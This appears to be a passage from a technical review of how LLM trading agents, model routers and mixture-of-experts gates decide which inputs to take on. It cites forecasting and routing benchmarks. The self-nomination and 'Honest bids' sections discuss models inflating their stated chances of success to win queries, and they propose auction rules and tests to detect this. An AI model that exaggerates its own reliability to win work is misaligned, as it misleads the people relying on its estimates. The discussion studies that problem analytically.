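Some tests don't let a model abstain. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used models' forecasts to bet $1 on every market in the Prophet Arena benchmark. GPT-5 got back 94.3 cents per dollar, and a strategy based on the market's own probabilities got back 89.9 cents. GPT-5 lost money even though its Brier score was slightly better than the market's (0.184 compared with 0.187). One likely reason is that it had to bet even when its forecast was close to the market price, where any edge was too small to cover trading costs.

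Simulating a bet on every question can show which bets a selective trader should have made. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) simulated a one-share bet on each question in a set from Polymarket. Where the price was between 40 and 60 cents, the best model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied, for a return of about 20%. Where the price implied near-certainty, the bets did no better than chance. This fits the pattern in ForecastBench. However, the simulation assumes that the model could always trade at the last quoted price. It also groups bets by market uncertainty, so it doesn't show that the model could tell which of its bets were good.

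Other tests let agents abstain. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, replayed four events from Kalshi, a US prediction market, and told GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to trade only when it saw a clear edge. It placed 603 orders and lost 2.77% of its money. An agent that traded at random placed 45 orders and lost 0.13%. The model lost about 5 cents per contract and the random agent about 6, so the model lost more mainly because it traded 25 times as many contracts. Four events are too few to show whether the model chose trades better than chance.

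*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for eight weeks. The models were instructed to trade only when they expected a profit, but each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. Trading less often wasn't a sign of better judgement. Grok 4.1 Fast made the fewest trades (129) and lost the most (30.8%), while Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades and lost 25.9%.

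The same models also traded on Polymarket for four weeks, where they could search for any market they liked. They lost an average of only 1.1%, but they made far fewer trades. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best return, exactly zero, because it made no trades. An early version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets there and still lost 1.85%. A win rate, like selective accuracy, can be high because the choices were easy. A trader who buys contracts at 90 cents, for example, has to win 90% of those bets to break even.

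Tao and colleagues tested abstention in two ways. In one, a fixed rule bet $1 whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than 5 points. Across 576 decision points, the rule made 214 to 278 trades per model, so it abstained roughly 52% to 63% of the time. When it sold each contract at the next decision point, it lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar. Trading costs explain some of this, but prices also tended to move against the model's bets. Holding the contracts until the outcome reduced the average loss to 4 to 6 cents, which could have been due to chance.

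In the other test, Gemini 3.8 Flash saw the price and decided for itself whether to trade. It traded 177 times and made no significant profit. Not trading sometimes meant keeping an earlier bet. Seeing the price improved its forecasts, but it kept about half of its original disagreement with the market. Keeping even a fifth seems to have been too much for the four models' average forecast.

Some of these disagreements arose because traders had information that the models' searches missed. For one new album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. A model relying on those projections would have estimated a very large edge in betting against the album, which sold 61,000. Where the models did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public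 information as to misreading.

| Test | Could the agent decline? | How often did it decline? | Did its chosen trades beat those it skipped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues | No | Never | No skipped trades |
| *AIA Forecaster* | Forecasts only, no trades | Not applicable | Not measured |
| PredictionMarketBench, Arora and Malpani | Yes | Not reported | Not measured |
| Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No overall rate; one model made no Polymarket trades | Not measured |
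| ForecastGym, fixed rule, Tao and colleagues | The rule declined for it | 52% to 63% | Not measured |
| ForecastGym, own decisions, Tao and colleagues | Yes | 177 trades at 576 decision points | Not measured |

Researchers could fill in the last column by recording a forecast for every market, including those the agent skips, and calculating what the skipped trades would have earned. If each trade were an independent $1 bet at a price of 50 cents, they would need more than 6,000 chosen trades and as many skipped ones to reliably detect a difference in returns of 5 cents per dollar.

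Other trading results are similar. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four agents made similar predictions and couldn't beat the betting market, but differed sharply in betting discipline. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), two large groups of agents traded cryptocurrencies, and neither could predict price movements well enough to have an edge. Results improved when *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster the same and added explicit rules for choosing trades, sizing them and limiting risk. But the sample was modest, and the improvement may have come from smaller bets rather than better choices.

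### Markets made of AI agents

An agent can abstain for the reason in the no-trade theorem only if it can work out what other traders' actions reveal. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gave three agents different pieces of information that together revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question, then had them trade with an automated dealer. In the two easier versions, the median market gave the right answer a probability of almost 100%. This fell to 73% in a harder version and 50% in the hardest, where agents had to reason about what others knew about one another's information, a kind of reasoning people also struggle with.

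More capable models from early 2026 did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. In the hardest version, fewer final prices strongly favored the wrong outcome and more were near 50%. An agent's profits rose with its own general ability and fell with the average ability of its group, as expected if profit depends on edge. These results cover final prices and profits, and don't compare the trades agents made with those they turned down.

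*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of ten copies of a small Llama model that bet only when their confidence in an answer exceeded its price. Because the copies were usually 90% to 100% confident, this rule gave them little reason to abstain until the price was high. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one copy alone. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

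The researchers report abstention rates only for the agents they told to bet against the truth. With eight such agents and two honest ones, the market was right 55.2% of the time. When the eight could skip trades where the price already strongly favoured an answer, they declined about 45% of them, and accuracy rose to 77.2%. Begin and colleagues warn that this gain may be an upper limit, because the honest agents' overconfidence pushed prices far enough to deter the others.

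## What goes wrong when a router picks the model?

Traders in a prediction market decide for themselves when to take part, but services that offer several language models often leave that decision to a *router*, a component that picks which model answers each query. Sending easy queries to cheap models can save a lot of money. But the router has to estimate every model's edge, even though a live router gets results only from the models it picks.

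### Three ways to choose a model

Most routers predict how well each model will do before any of them answers. To build one, a developer runs every model on questions with known answers and records which models were right and what each answer cost. When a new query arrives, the router estimates each model's chance of being right, for example by looking up how the models did on similar questions. It then picks the model with the highest value of

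(1 − *λ*)*p* − *λc*,

where *p* is the estimated chance of a right answer, *c* is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and *λ* is the weight on cost. Suppose a large model has a 90% chance of being right at a cost of 1, and a small one has an 80% chance at a cost of 0.1. The router picks the small model whenever *λ* is above 0.1.

RouteLLM, an early router from 2024, chose between one strong model and one weak one. Its developers trained it on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that RouteLLM cut costs by up to half.

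A *cascade* tries a cheap model first, and a scoring program estimates whether the answer is reliable. If the score is high enough, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the query goes to a more expensive model. FrugalGPT popularized this design in 2023. A cascade can use the actual answer to decide whether to escalate, instead of only the question, but every discarded answer still costs money. If the cheap model costs 1 cent per query and the expensive one costs 10, a cascade that escalates 30% of queries costs 4 cents per query on average. It is cheaper than always using the expensive model as long as it escalates less than 90% of queries.

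In *self-nomination*, each model reads the query and volunteers or bids for it, perhaps by stating its chance of success. This can use private information that a router lacks, but it also encourages exaggeration. Even if no model exaggerates, the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated its chances.

### When low confidence is a bad reason to escalate

A cascade that escalates whenever the cheap model's confidence is low departs from the deferral rule because it ignores how well the expensive model would do. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum et al., 2023) identifies three situations where relying on confidence alone can fail. First, the expensive model may be a specialist that is good at only some kinds of question. Second, the reference answers to some questions may be unreliable or ambiguous, so the cheap model is unsure but a better model would be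 no more accurate. Third, the questions may differ from those in the training data, so confidence no longer tracks accuracy.

Suppose a cascade gets equal numbers of everyday questions, hard mathematics problems and ambiguous questions. The cheap model is right on 95% of the everyday questions, 65% of the mathematics problems and 50% of the ambiguous questions, and its confidence matches those figures. The expensive model is right on 97%, 95% and 50%. If the budget covers escalating only a third of the queries, a confidence threshold sends the ambiguous ones to the expensive model, and overall accuracy stays at 70%. Escalating the mathematics problems instead would cost the same and raise accuracy to 80%.

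A developer can avoid this by training a separate program to predict when the second model will give a better answer than the first. Training it requires answers from both models on the same questions, including questions the cascade would not normally escalate.

### Routers against the best single model

The simplest alternative to routing is to send every query to the best model. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers with this baseline using 13 leading models, of which GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy. The best results were a 4% relative gain in accuracy over GPT-5 and a 31.7% cut in cost at the same accuracy. Several routers did worse than GPT-5 alone. Two early routers, FrugalGPT and HybridLLM, struggled to save money without losing accuracy.

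OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5. It used its own larger set of models, which the researchers couldn't change, so its score reflects those models as well as the routing. Avengers-Pro, a router that some of the same researchers had developed, had the best trade-off between accuracy and cost at almost every price.

*LLMRouter* (2026) reports more favorable results. Its learned routers did 14.6% better than the strongest fixed model, which would be equivalent to raising accuracy from 60% to about 69%. Its tests include images, video, time series and users' personal preferences as well as ordinary questions. That variety may explain part of the difference, because simulations by Fowler and colleagues show that a perfect router gains more as topics become more varied. Simpler routers did best under tighter cost limits.

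More sophisticated routers don't seem to be much more accurate. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The five best methods on each benchmark differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. One of the top methods simply looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. Even the best router was 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which always picks a model that gets the question right if there is one.

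Routers mostly learn which models are good overall. Lu and colleagues examined how routers handle questions that few models can answer. The routers chose models in nearly the same proportions as they did on all questions, although which models were right varied much more. These hard questions accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between real routers and a perfect one. Li and colleagues found something similar with 20 small models. When at most three of them were right, two leading routers picked a right one only 23% to 25% of the time, compared with at most 15% for picking at random.

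Good routers can disagree about which model to use on up to 70% of questions and still be nearly equally accurate, because each gains on some questions what it loses on others. Lu and colleagues also tried 13 times as many training questions, a larger program for reading the query and more thorough training, which together raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points. They suggest giving routers part of each model's attempt, since it may not be possible to predict from the question alone which model will fail.

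### How good could a perfect router be?

Researchers overestimate the gap between a real router and a perfect one because they pick the best model for each question after seeing the results. Language models can give a different answer each time, so a model that was right once may have been lucky. Counting that luck as skill inflates the perfect router's estimated score, a winner's curse that applies to every question.

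Suppose every model has a 50% chance of being right on each question, and the models' errors are independent. Then no router can do better than 50%. The table shows the accuracy an evaluator would estimate by averaging each model's results on a question and keeping the highest average.

| Number of models | 1 answer from each | 10 answers from each | 100 answers from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 53% |
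| 10 | 99.9% | 74% | 58% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 79% | 59% |

Fowler and colleagues derive the pattern for scores that follow a normal distribution. If each of *L* models answers a question *G* times, the standard deviation of its average score is *σ*/√*G*, where *σ* is the standard deviation for a single answer. When the models are equally good, the highest of the *L* averages exceeds their true score by roughly

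*σ*√(2 ln *L* / *G*).

The excess grows slowly with the number of models, and it halves when each model gives four times as many answers. The formula predicts these trends better than the size of the excess. For ten models with ten answers each, it gives an excess of 34 points, while the table shows 24.

The derivation assumes that the models are equally good only to keep it simple. Fowler and colleagues simulated models of varying ability whose answers were either right or wrong. The bias again shrank in proportion to 1/√*G* once *G* was large, though it shrank faster or slower when the models' results were correlated. Correlation also made the bias smaller overall. There is no bias on questions that each model always gets right or always gets wrong.

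They then collected ten answers from each of 21 models to every question in 16 tests, mostly of programming. To remove the bias, they measured how the estimate fell as they included more answers, then extrapolated the curve to an unlimited number of answers. Ten answers are few for this, so they checked the method on simulated data and against a second method, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's skill by topic.

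| What is measured | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model on each test | 82.4% |
| Perfect router, corrected for luck | 88.8% |
| Perfect router, uncorrected, ten answers per model | 89.4% |
| One answer from every model, keeping a right one if there is any | 91.7% |

The 91.7% in the last row is the accuracy an evaluator would report for a perfect router after running each model once. It is about 9 points above the best single model's accuracy, and roughly 3 of those points are luck that a router couldn't have predicted. To reach 91.7%, a service would have to run all the models on every query and have a perfect judge of their answers.

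With ten answers per model, the correction is usually small, but on the programming test BigCodeBench it lowered the estimate from 53.6% to 49.1%. The bias is larger for cost because a few answers are much more expensive than the rest. On a test of command-line tasks, the uncorrected estimate of a perfect router's cost was about 35% too low.

Fowler and colleagues report that, after correction, a perfect router would make 54% fewer errors than the best model on each test. This figure averages the percentage reductions across tests, so a fall from 4.9 to 0.7 errors per 100 questions counts as much as a fall from 64 to 51. Averaging the error rates first gives a smaller improvement, from 17.6 to 11.2 errors per 100, or 36%. The researchers also estimate that a perfect router could match the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. All of them hold positions at Martian, which develops routers.

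Lu and colleagues checked their own gap by having each model answer ten times and counting it as right if most of its answers were correct. A perfect router's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. This correction is slightly different, since a model that is right six times out of ten counts as always right, but both studies suggest most of the gap is real. Even the corrected figure assumes the router knows each model's exact chance of success on every question, and existing routers are far from knowing this.

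### Overpaying for strong models

A router can also waste money without choosing any wrong answers. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested routers on RouterBench, a set of recorded results from 11 models. As they raised the spending limit, several routers sent almost every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. A router that always picked the cheapest model that answered correctly would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

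A router can overpay only when a cheaper model would have done equally well. That was true of 94.7% of queries in RouterBench, but only 14.2% in MixInstruct, a collection whose finely graded scores rarely tie.

Lai and colleagues tested why routers choose the expensive model in such cases. When they gave equally good models random scores, the expensive one won about half the time. When they added a small bonus for models that had done better in training, it won 68% to 79% of the time across four collections. When they assigned the same bonuses to models at random, it again won about 50% of the time. Uncertainty therefore doesn't favor expensive models by itself, but it does when combined with a slight general preference for them.

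Real routers have such a preference. Lai and colleagues split each router's score for a model into the model's average score and an adjustment for the particular query. In three common types of router, the average alone favored the expensive model in 93% to 99% of these ties, compared with 46% to 49% for the adjustment alone. The preference remained when the routers handled queries from their training data, so unfamiliar queries weren't the main cause.

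The preference comes partly from the shrinkage that protects against the winner's curse. Suppose two models are both certain to answer an easy question correctly, but one is right on 80% of all questions and the other on 70%. A router that shrinks its estimates towards those averages might predict 92% and 88%, then choose the first model at ten times the price for an advantage that doesn't exist. The averages do help when one model really is better, and Lai and colleagues found that removing them often led to worse answers. They instead trained a router to rank models by quality and to prefer the cheaper one when quality is about equal, and they report that it was consistently more cost-efficient.

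### The answers a router never gets

Benchmarks record every model's answer to every question. A live router usually gets an answer only from the model it picks, so it doesn't learn how the others would have answered, just as a judge doesn't learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Suppose model A is known to be right 75% of the time, and a router tries a new model, B, on ten queries. B's true accuracy is 80%, but it still has a 32% chance of getting seven or fewer right. If the router then drops B because its record is below 75%, it gets no more evidence about B and never corrects the mistake. If B were instead worse than A but started with a lucky streak, the router would keep using it, and B's record would soon fall and correct the mistake. Over time, a router like this wrongly rejects more and more models.

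The usual remedy is random exploration, which sends a small share of queries to models the router wouldn't otherwise choose. Suppose a service gets 10,000 queries a day and spreads 2% of them evenly over ten such models. If those models are on average 15 points less accurate than the usual choice, exploration causes about 30 extra wrong answers a day. Each model gets 20 queries a day, and it takes about 560 queries to reliably distinguish 80% accuracy from 75%. The router would therefore need four weeks to detect that one of these models is better overall. Detecting this separately for each of ten topics would take most of a year, and the developer may replace the model before then.

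An operator can avoid the extra wrong answers by running the neglected model in the background while showing the user the usual answer. This takes more computing time, and someone still has to mark the hidden answers. Exploration can also be more selective. A method called LinUCB adds a bonus to a model's score when there is little evidence about it, so little-tested models get more trials than those with long, poor records. In tests by Lu and colleagues, LinUCB averaged 74.7% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for the best router. But those tests used a fixed set of questions on which every model's result was already known, so they don't show how much exploration would help in a live service.

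Live records can be misleading even for models that the router uses often. If it sends easy queries to a fast model and hard ones to a slow model, the fast model might be right 90% of the time and the slow one 70%, even though the slow model would do better on both kinds of query. A developer who retrained the router on those success rates, without adjusting for difficulty, would make it send more queries to the weaker model.

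### Honest bids

With self-nomination, the models supply the missing estimates, but a model can benefit from exaggerating if winning a query earns it a reward. A remedy from auction theory is to have each model bid its chance of being right and let the highest bidder answer. The winner gains 1 point if it is right and loses points equal to the second-highest bid whether or not it is right. A model with a 70% chance that bids 90% against a rival's 80% wins the query but loses 0.1 points on average. If a model's chance of being right doesn't depend on what the others know, no other bid gives it a higher expected score than bidding that chance.

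This makes honest bids profitable, but it doesn't make them accurate. If a small model overestimates itself far more than a stronger one does, as in *Blind Spots*, it could win work that should have gone to the stronger model, even if both bid what they believed. The payments also influence a model only if its training or instructions lead it to take them into account.

A researcher could distinguish dishonesty from error by asking a model for the same estimate with and without a reward for winning. If its bids are higher with the reward, the model is exaggerating. If they are equally high both times, it is probably just overconfident. Assigning some tasks at random would show how accurate the bids are, including those that would have lost. A router could then lower each model's bids by the amount that model is usually overconfident.

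### Letting the chosen model decline

A router can work without bids if the model it picks can refuse. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an assistant for merchants who use Shopify, an e-commerce company. A coordinating model passes each request to a smaller, specialized model called a sub-agent. One sub-agent finds groups of customers, and another answers questions about sales and other business figures.

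Before the change, sub-agents often attempted requests they couldn't carry out. When a merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50, the sub-agent had no access to age or gender, so it searched for customers with tags such as "male". It found none, and the assistant told the merchant there were no such customers.

Xie and colleagues trained the sub-agents to decline requests and give one of four reasons: the request is ambiguous, it lacks necessary information, the sub-agent can't do it, or it belongs with another sub-agent. The coordinator can then ask the merchant a question, explain the limitation or send the request elsewhere. A refusal without a reason wouldn't show whether another sub-agent could handle the request better.

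With training, the share of acceptable responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in the instructions, without training, raised it only to 70.5%. Almost all the improvement came from the customer-search sub-agent, which had reason to decline about 24% of its requests. The other sub-agent had reason to decline fewer than 2% of its requests, and its answers were no more accurate than before.

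A language model judged those responses, but outside experts also reviewed 2,000 real queries. They rated 84% of sessions successful with the new sub-agents and 71.5% with the old ones. When the new sub-agents declined, they were right to do so 93% of the time. But they declined only 70% of the requests they couldn't properly handle and attempted the rest.

Training the sub-agents had a one-time cost of $3,293, including preparing the examples. Checking every request with a separate model would cost about $90,000 a month for 10 million queries.

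### Routing in ChatGPT

The best-known router was part of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answered instead, so which model answered a question could depend on how many the user had already asked.

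OpenAI trained the router continuously on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. Users may switch to the reasoning model when they notice a bad answer, but they have no reason to switch if they believe a confidently worded mistake. The router would then learn least from the errors that users find hardest to detect.

The system card mainly gives results for the individual models. On SimpleQA, the reasoning model got 55% right and the fast one 46%. If the router had sent a random 10% of those questions to the reasoning model, the service would have scored about 47%. The best model's score can therefore be much higher than the accuracy that users of the routed service get.

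Users objected to the router within days, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. OpenAI soon let them choose between automatic, fast and reasoning modes, according to Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again*. In December 2025, it stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents this as a way to save money.

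In March 2026, OpenAI moved automatic switching for other subscribers into a settings menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. By the time GPT-6 reached ChatGPT, paying users were choosing how long the model should think. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, business accounts have a setting that adds thinking automatically, but it isn't available on the website for the Plus and Pro plans. Most of the routing has therefore passed to users, who have to judge how hard a question is before they see an answer. People who don't realize a question is hard have little reason to choose a slower setting.

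## Do the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model choose their inputs?

Many language models also do a kind of internal routing. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many sub-networks, called experts, but uses only a few of them to process each *token* (a word or part of a word). This lets a developer build a much larger model without a matching rise in the computation needed to run it. The experts are parts of one model and don't answer questions separately. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 12 layers of 64 experts each, in which eight experts per layer process each token. A 100-token reply therefore involves 9,600 pairings of a token with an expert.

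In most mixture-of-experts models, a small component called a gate assigns tokens to the experts, so the experts don't choose their inputs. In a few newer designs, the experts' own responses determine which tokens they process. This only partly resembles adverse selection, because the "choice" is a ranking of numbers and an expert has no individual score that would benefit from avoiding hard tokens.

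### How a gate picks experts

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the kind of gate that most later designs build on. Each token reaches the gate as a list of numbers, *x*. The gate multiplies these by learned weights to give every expert a score, keeps the *k* highest scores and converts them into shares, *g*, that add up to 1. The layer's output is

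*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*),

where *E*₁(*x*) is the first expert's output, and *g* is zero for every expert outside the top *k*. Suppose that four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* is 2. The usual conversion, called softmax, makes each share proportional to *e* raised to the score, so the first expert gets 73% and the second 27%. The model saves computing time by not running the other two.

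Training adjusts the gate and the experts together to improve the whole model's next-token predictions. An expert's score therefore only has to lead to good predictions when the gate uses it. Unlike a model's stated confidence, it is not meant to estimate the chance of being right.

### Why early favourites dominate

At the start of training, the experts are nearly interchangeable, but chance gives some of them slightly higher scores. Those experts process more tokens, so they improve faster, and the gate learns to score them even higher. The others improve little because they learn only from the few tokens they process. Shazeer and colleagues call this imbalance "self-reinforcing".

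In one model that used four of 256 experts for each word, an even split would have given each expert about 1.6% of the words. With nothing to correct the imbalance, the busiest expert got 17.8 times the average, or about 28%, and most of the model's capacity went to waste. The model's perplexity was 39.8, which means it was roughly as uncertain about each word as if there were 39.8 equally likely options. With penalties for uneven use, the busiest expert got at most 1.5 times the average and perplexity fell to about 35.6.

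Imbalance also slows a model down. Developers often place experts on different chips, and all the chips must wait for the busiest one. Each expert can hold only a limited number of tokens at a time. If the gate sends it more, the surplus tokens skip the expert and pass to the next layer unchanged.

### What balancing costs

The usual remedy adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its common form:

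*λn*(*f*₁*P*₁ + *f*₂*P*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*P*ₙ),

where *n* is the number of experts, *f* is the share of tokens an expert gets, *P* is the average probability the gate assigns to it, and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. With two experts and a *λ* of 1, an even split gives a penalty of 1. If one expert gets 90% of the tokens and an average probability of 80%, the penalty is 2 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or 1.48.

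This penalty does not depend on which expert suits which token, so a strong penalty can push tokens towards experts that handle them badly. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that a weak penalty let a few experts dominate, while a strong one noticeably worsened the model's predictions.

They replaced the penalty with a bias added to each expert's score. After each batch of training text, they lower the bias of every expert that got more tokens than average and raise the bias of those that got fewer. Suppose a token scores 0.60 for expert A and 0.50 for expert B, and the biases are −0.10 and +0.05. The adjusted scores are 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B, so the token goes to B. The bias affects only the selection, so B's output is still weighted by its original score of 0.50.

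In a model with 3 billion parameters, the busiest expert's load was 52% above average with the penalty and 4% above average with the bias. Perplexity improved only from 7.97 to 7.92, and it barely changed in a smaller model with a softmax gate. The bias still sends some tokens to experts with lower scores, and because it is adjusted based on past batches, it evens out the load over time but not within every batch.

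Equal loads don't guarantee that experts specialize. *What Gets Activated* (2026) reports that gates tend to form a small group of generalist experts that are active across many kinds of task.

### When experts pick tokens

An ordinary gate ranks the experts for each token. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, reversed this by ranking the tokens for each expert. Every expert takes its *k* highest-scoring tokens, where

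*k* = *nc*/*e*.

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the batch, *e* is the number of experts, and *c* is the average number of experts per token. Every expert gets the same load without any penalty, but a token may go to several experts or none.

Suppose a batch has four tokens, there are two experts, and *c* is 1, so each expert takes two tokens. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Token | Score for A | Score for B | Ordinary gate, one expert per token | Expert choice, two tokens per expert |
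|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.3 | 0.2 | A | None |
| striker | 0.9 | 0.4 | A | A |
| scored | 0.8 | 0.7 | A | A and B |
| twice | 0.6 | 0.5 | A | B |

The ordinary gate sends everything to A and leaves B idle. If A had room for only two tokens and took them in order, it would process "The" and "striker", and the other two would skip the layer. With expert choice, both experts are full, but both take "scored" and neither takes "The".

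A similar gap can appear when several language models each answer the questions they are most confident about. Zhou and colleagues' actual scores come closer to measuring edge, because each token's scores across all the experts add up to 1, so a high score for one expert means low scores for the rest. With only two experts, the two would rank the tokens in opposite orders, so the four places in this example would cover all four tokens. With three or more experts, some tokens can still go unchosen.

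In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the largest model using this method reached the same perplexity in less than half as many training steps as one whose gate picked two experts per token. After further training on 11 language tasks, it averaged 92.6%, compared with 90.3% for the other model. In a smaller model, most tokens got one or two experts, 23% got three or four, and about 3% got more.

Giving some tokens more experts than others seems to be part of the benefit. Capping each token at two experts lowered average accuracy from 84.0% to 83.2%, while a cap of three made no difference. A fixed rule that assigned each token to an expert by its ID number also balanced the load, but scored only 81.3%. Leaving some tokens without an expert may be a reasonable tradeoff for giving others more, since those tokens still pass through the model's other layers.

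In a Google Research post with the same title, Zhou (2022) adds that ordinary gates need two to eight times the calculated capacity to avoid dropping tokens. Expert choice doesn't need this extra capacity because each expert's load is known in advance.

### Selection that depends on later tokens

Expert choice has a serious problem in models that write text. Finding an expert's top tokens requires comparing all the tokens in the batch, including later ones in the same sentence, which don't exist yet while the model is writing.

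During training, later tokens are present, so the experts' selections can leak information about them. An expert that skips a token may reveal that a higher-scoring one follows. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a model with nine mixture-of-experts layers and 16 experts, two of them active per token on average, these selections could carry more than 50 bits of information per token. About 15 bits are enough to identify one of the 32,000 tokens in their vocabulary. When they made experts choose within short stretches of text, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) fell by about 10%, which suggested a leak. Shuffling the tokens before selection removed the drop.

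*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) replaces the comparison between tokens with a cutoff for each expert, based on a running average from earlier tokens. An expert processes any token that scores above its cutoff, so the choice doesn't depend on later tokens. Another option is to compare tokens from different users' texts at the same moment, but then which experts process one user's text depends on what other users are writing. This makes results less stable and raises privacy concerns.

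### When experts select themselves

Both an ordinary gate and expert choice rely on scores from a component outside the experts. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* that this component can only predict what each expert does well. They removed it and had every expert begin processing every token. Only the experts whose activations are largest overall continue. This is the closest that mixture-of-experts models come to selection on private information, because the activations arise inside the expert.

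Lv and colleagues first tried this on two finished models by removing their gates without retraining. Mixtral kept up to 95% of its accuracy and Phi-3.5 up to 71%. These figures overstate how well the method worked, because the tests were multiple choice. On a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, Phi-3.5 fell from 78% to at most 38%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Response strength was therefore a usable signal in one model and a poor one in the other, though neither had been trained to use it this way.

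Models trained with self-selection from the start did slightly better than ordinary ones. With 732 million parameters, the best self-selecting model averaged 44.5% on eight tasks, compared with 43.7% for the best ordinary model. Both were near chance on several tasks, so this is modest evidence. An ordinary model with a much larger gate still did worse, which suggests that the source of the routing scores mattered more than the number of parameters used to compute them.

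An expert that responds strongly to every input, which Lv and colleagues call "egoistic", would be the equivalent of an overconfident model. They tracked response strength during training and found that experts in the same layer soon settled at similar levels. In an early phase without a balancing penalty, some experts responded much more weakly than others, but the difference disappeared as training continued.

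Self-selection takes more computation as the number of experts grows, because every expert does some work on every token. With eight experts per layer, the fastest version ran at 97% of an ordinary model's speed. In their later paper on coupling experts and routers, Lv and colleagues report that a model with 64 experts per layer took 1.6 times as many hours to train, and that one with 256 was impractical to train.

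That paper therefore keeps the gate and ties it more closely to the experts. The gate's learned weights for an expert roughly describe the tokens that expert should get, so they can serve as a sample token. During training, every expert processes every sample, and a penalty applies if the wrong expert responds too strongly. This is like testing each model on a few questions instead of having every model attempt every query. The method added less than 1% to training time and raised a 15-billion-parameter model's score on the general-knowledge exam from 63.5% to 64.6%. Forcing experts to specialize too much made results worse, perhaps because the model then couldn't find eight suitable experts for every token.

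Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, go further and remove the comparison between experts. Each expert processes a token if its own response exceeds a threshold learned in training. In the smallest models, this method had a perplexity of 28.3, compared with 30.3 for self-selection with a ranking and 31.2 for an ordinary gate. In the largest, with about 0.8 billion parameters, it had a perplexity of 20.0, compared with 24.6 for an ordinary gate. But the largest model with an ordinary gate had barely improved on one about a third of its size, so it may have been a weak baseline.

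With separate thresholds, every expert might accept a token, or none might. Liu and colleagues still needed a penalty during training to even out the tokens per expert and the experts per token, because local decisions alone didn't divide the work efficiently.

A mixture-of-experts model may not need a separately learned gate either. *Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) uses part of the token's list of numbers directly as the experts' scores. The resulting models did about as well as those with a learned gate and used their experts more evenly, without a balancing penalty.

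### Routes the model never tries

A gate that has learned to balance its experts can still choose badly. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping a trained model fixed and sending the same token through different sets of experts, using the same amount of compute each time. It then compared the probability each route gave to the next token in reasoning known to be correct.

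In four open models studied by Yoon and colleagues, the gate chose well on tokens where the model was confident. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, its scores barely indicated which route was better, even though better routes consistently existed. The researchers could identify those routes only because they knew the correct next token, so a real gate could probably capture only part of the gain. Routers between whole models have a similar weakness, as they do worst on questions that few models can answer.

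They trace the problem to training, which scores only the route the model takes. A balancing penalty doesn't help because it depends on how many tokens each expert gets, not on how well another expert would have handled them.

### What carries over to whole models

A router that learns only from the language models it picks has the same gap in its evidence, and in both cases an early favourite can keep its place. Inside a mixture of experts, the favourite improves because processing tokens trains it. But a finished language model doesn't improve by answering more queries, so the other models may be just as good as before.

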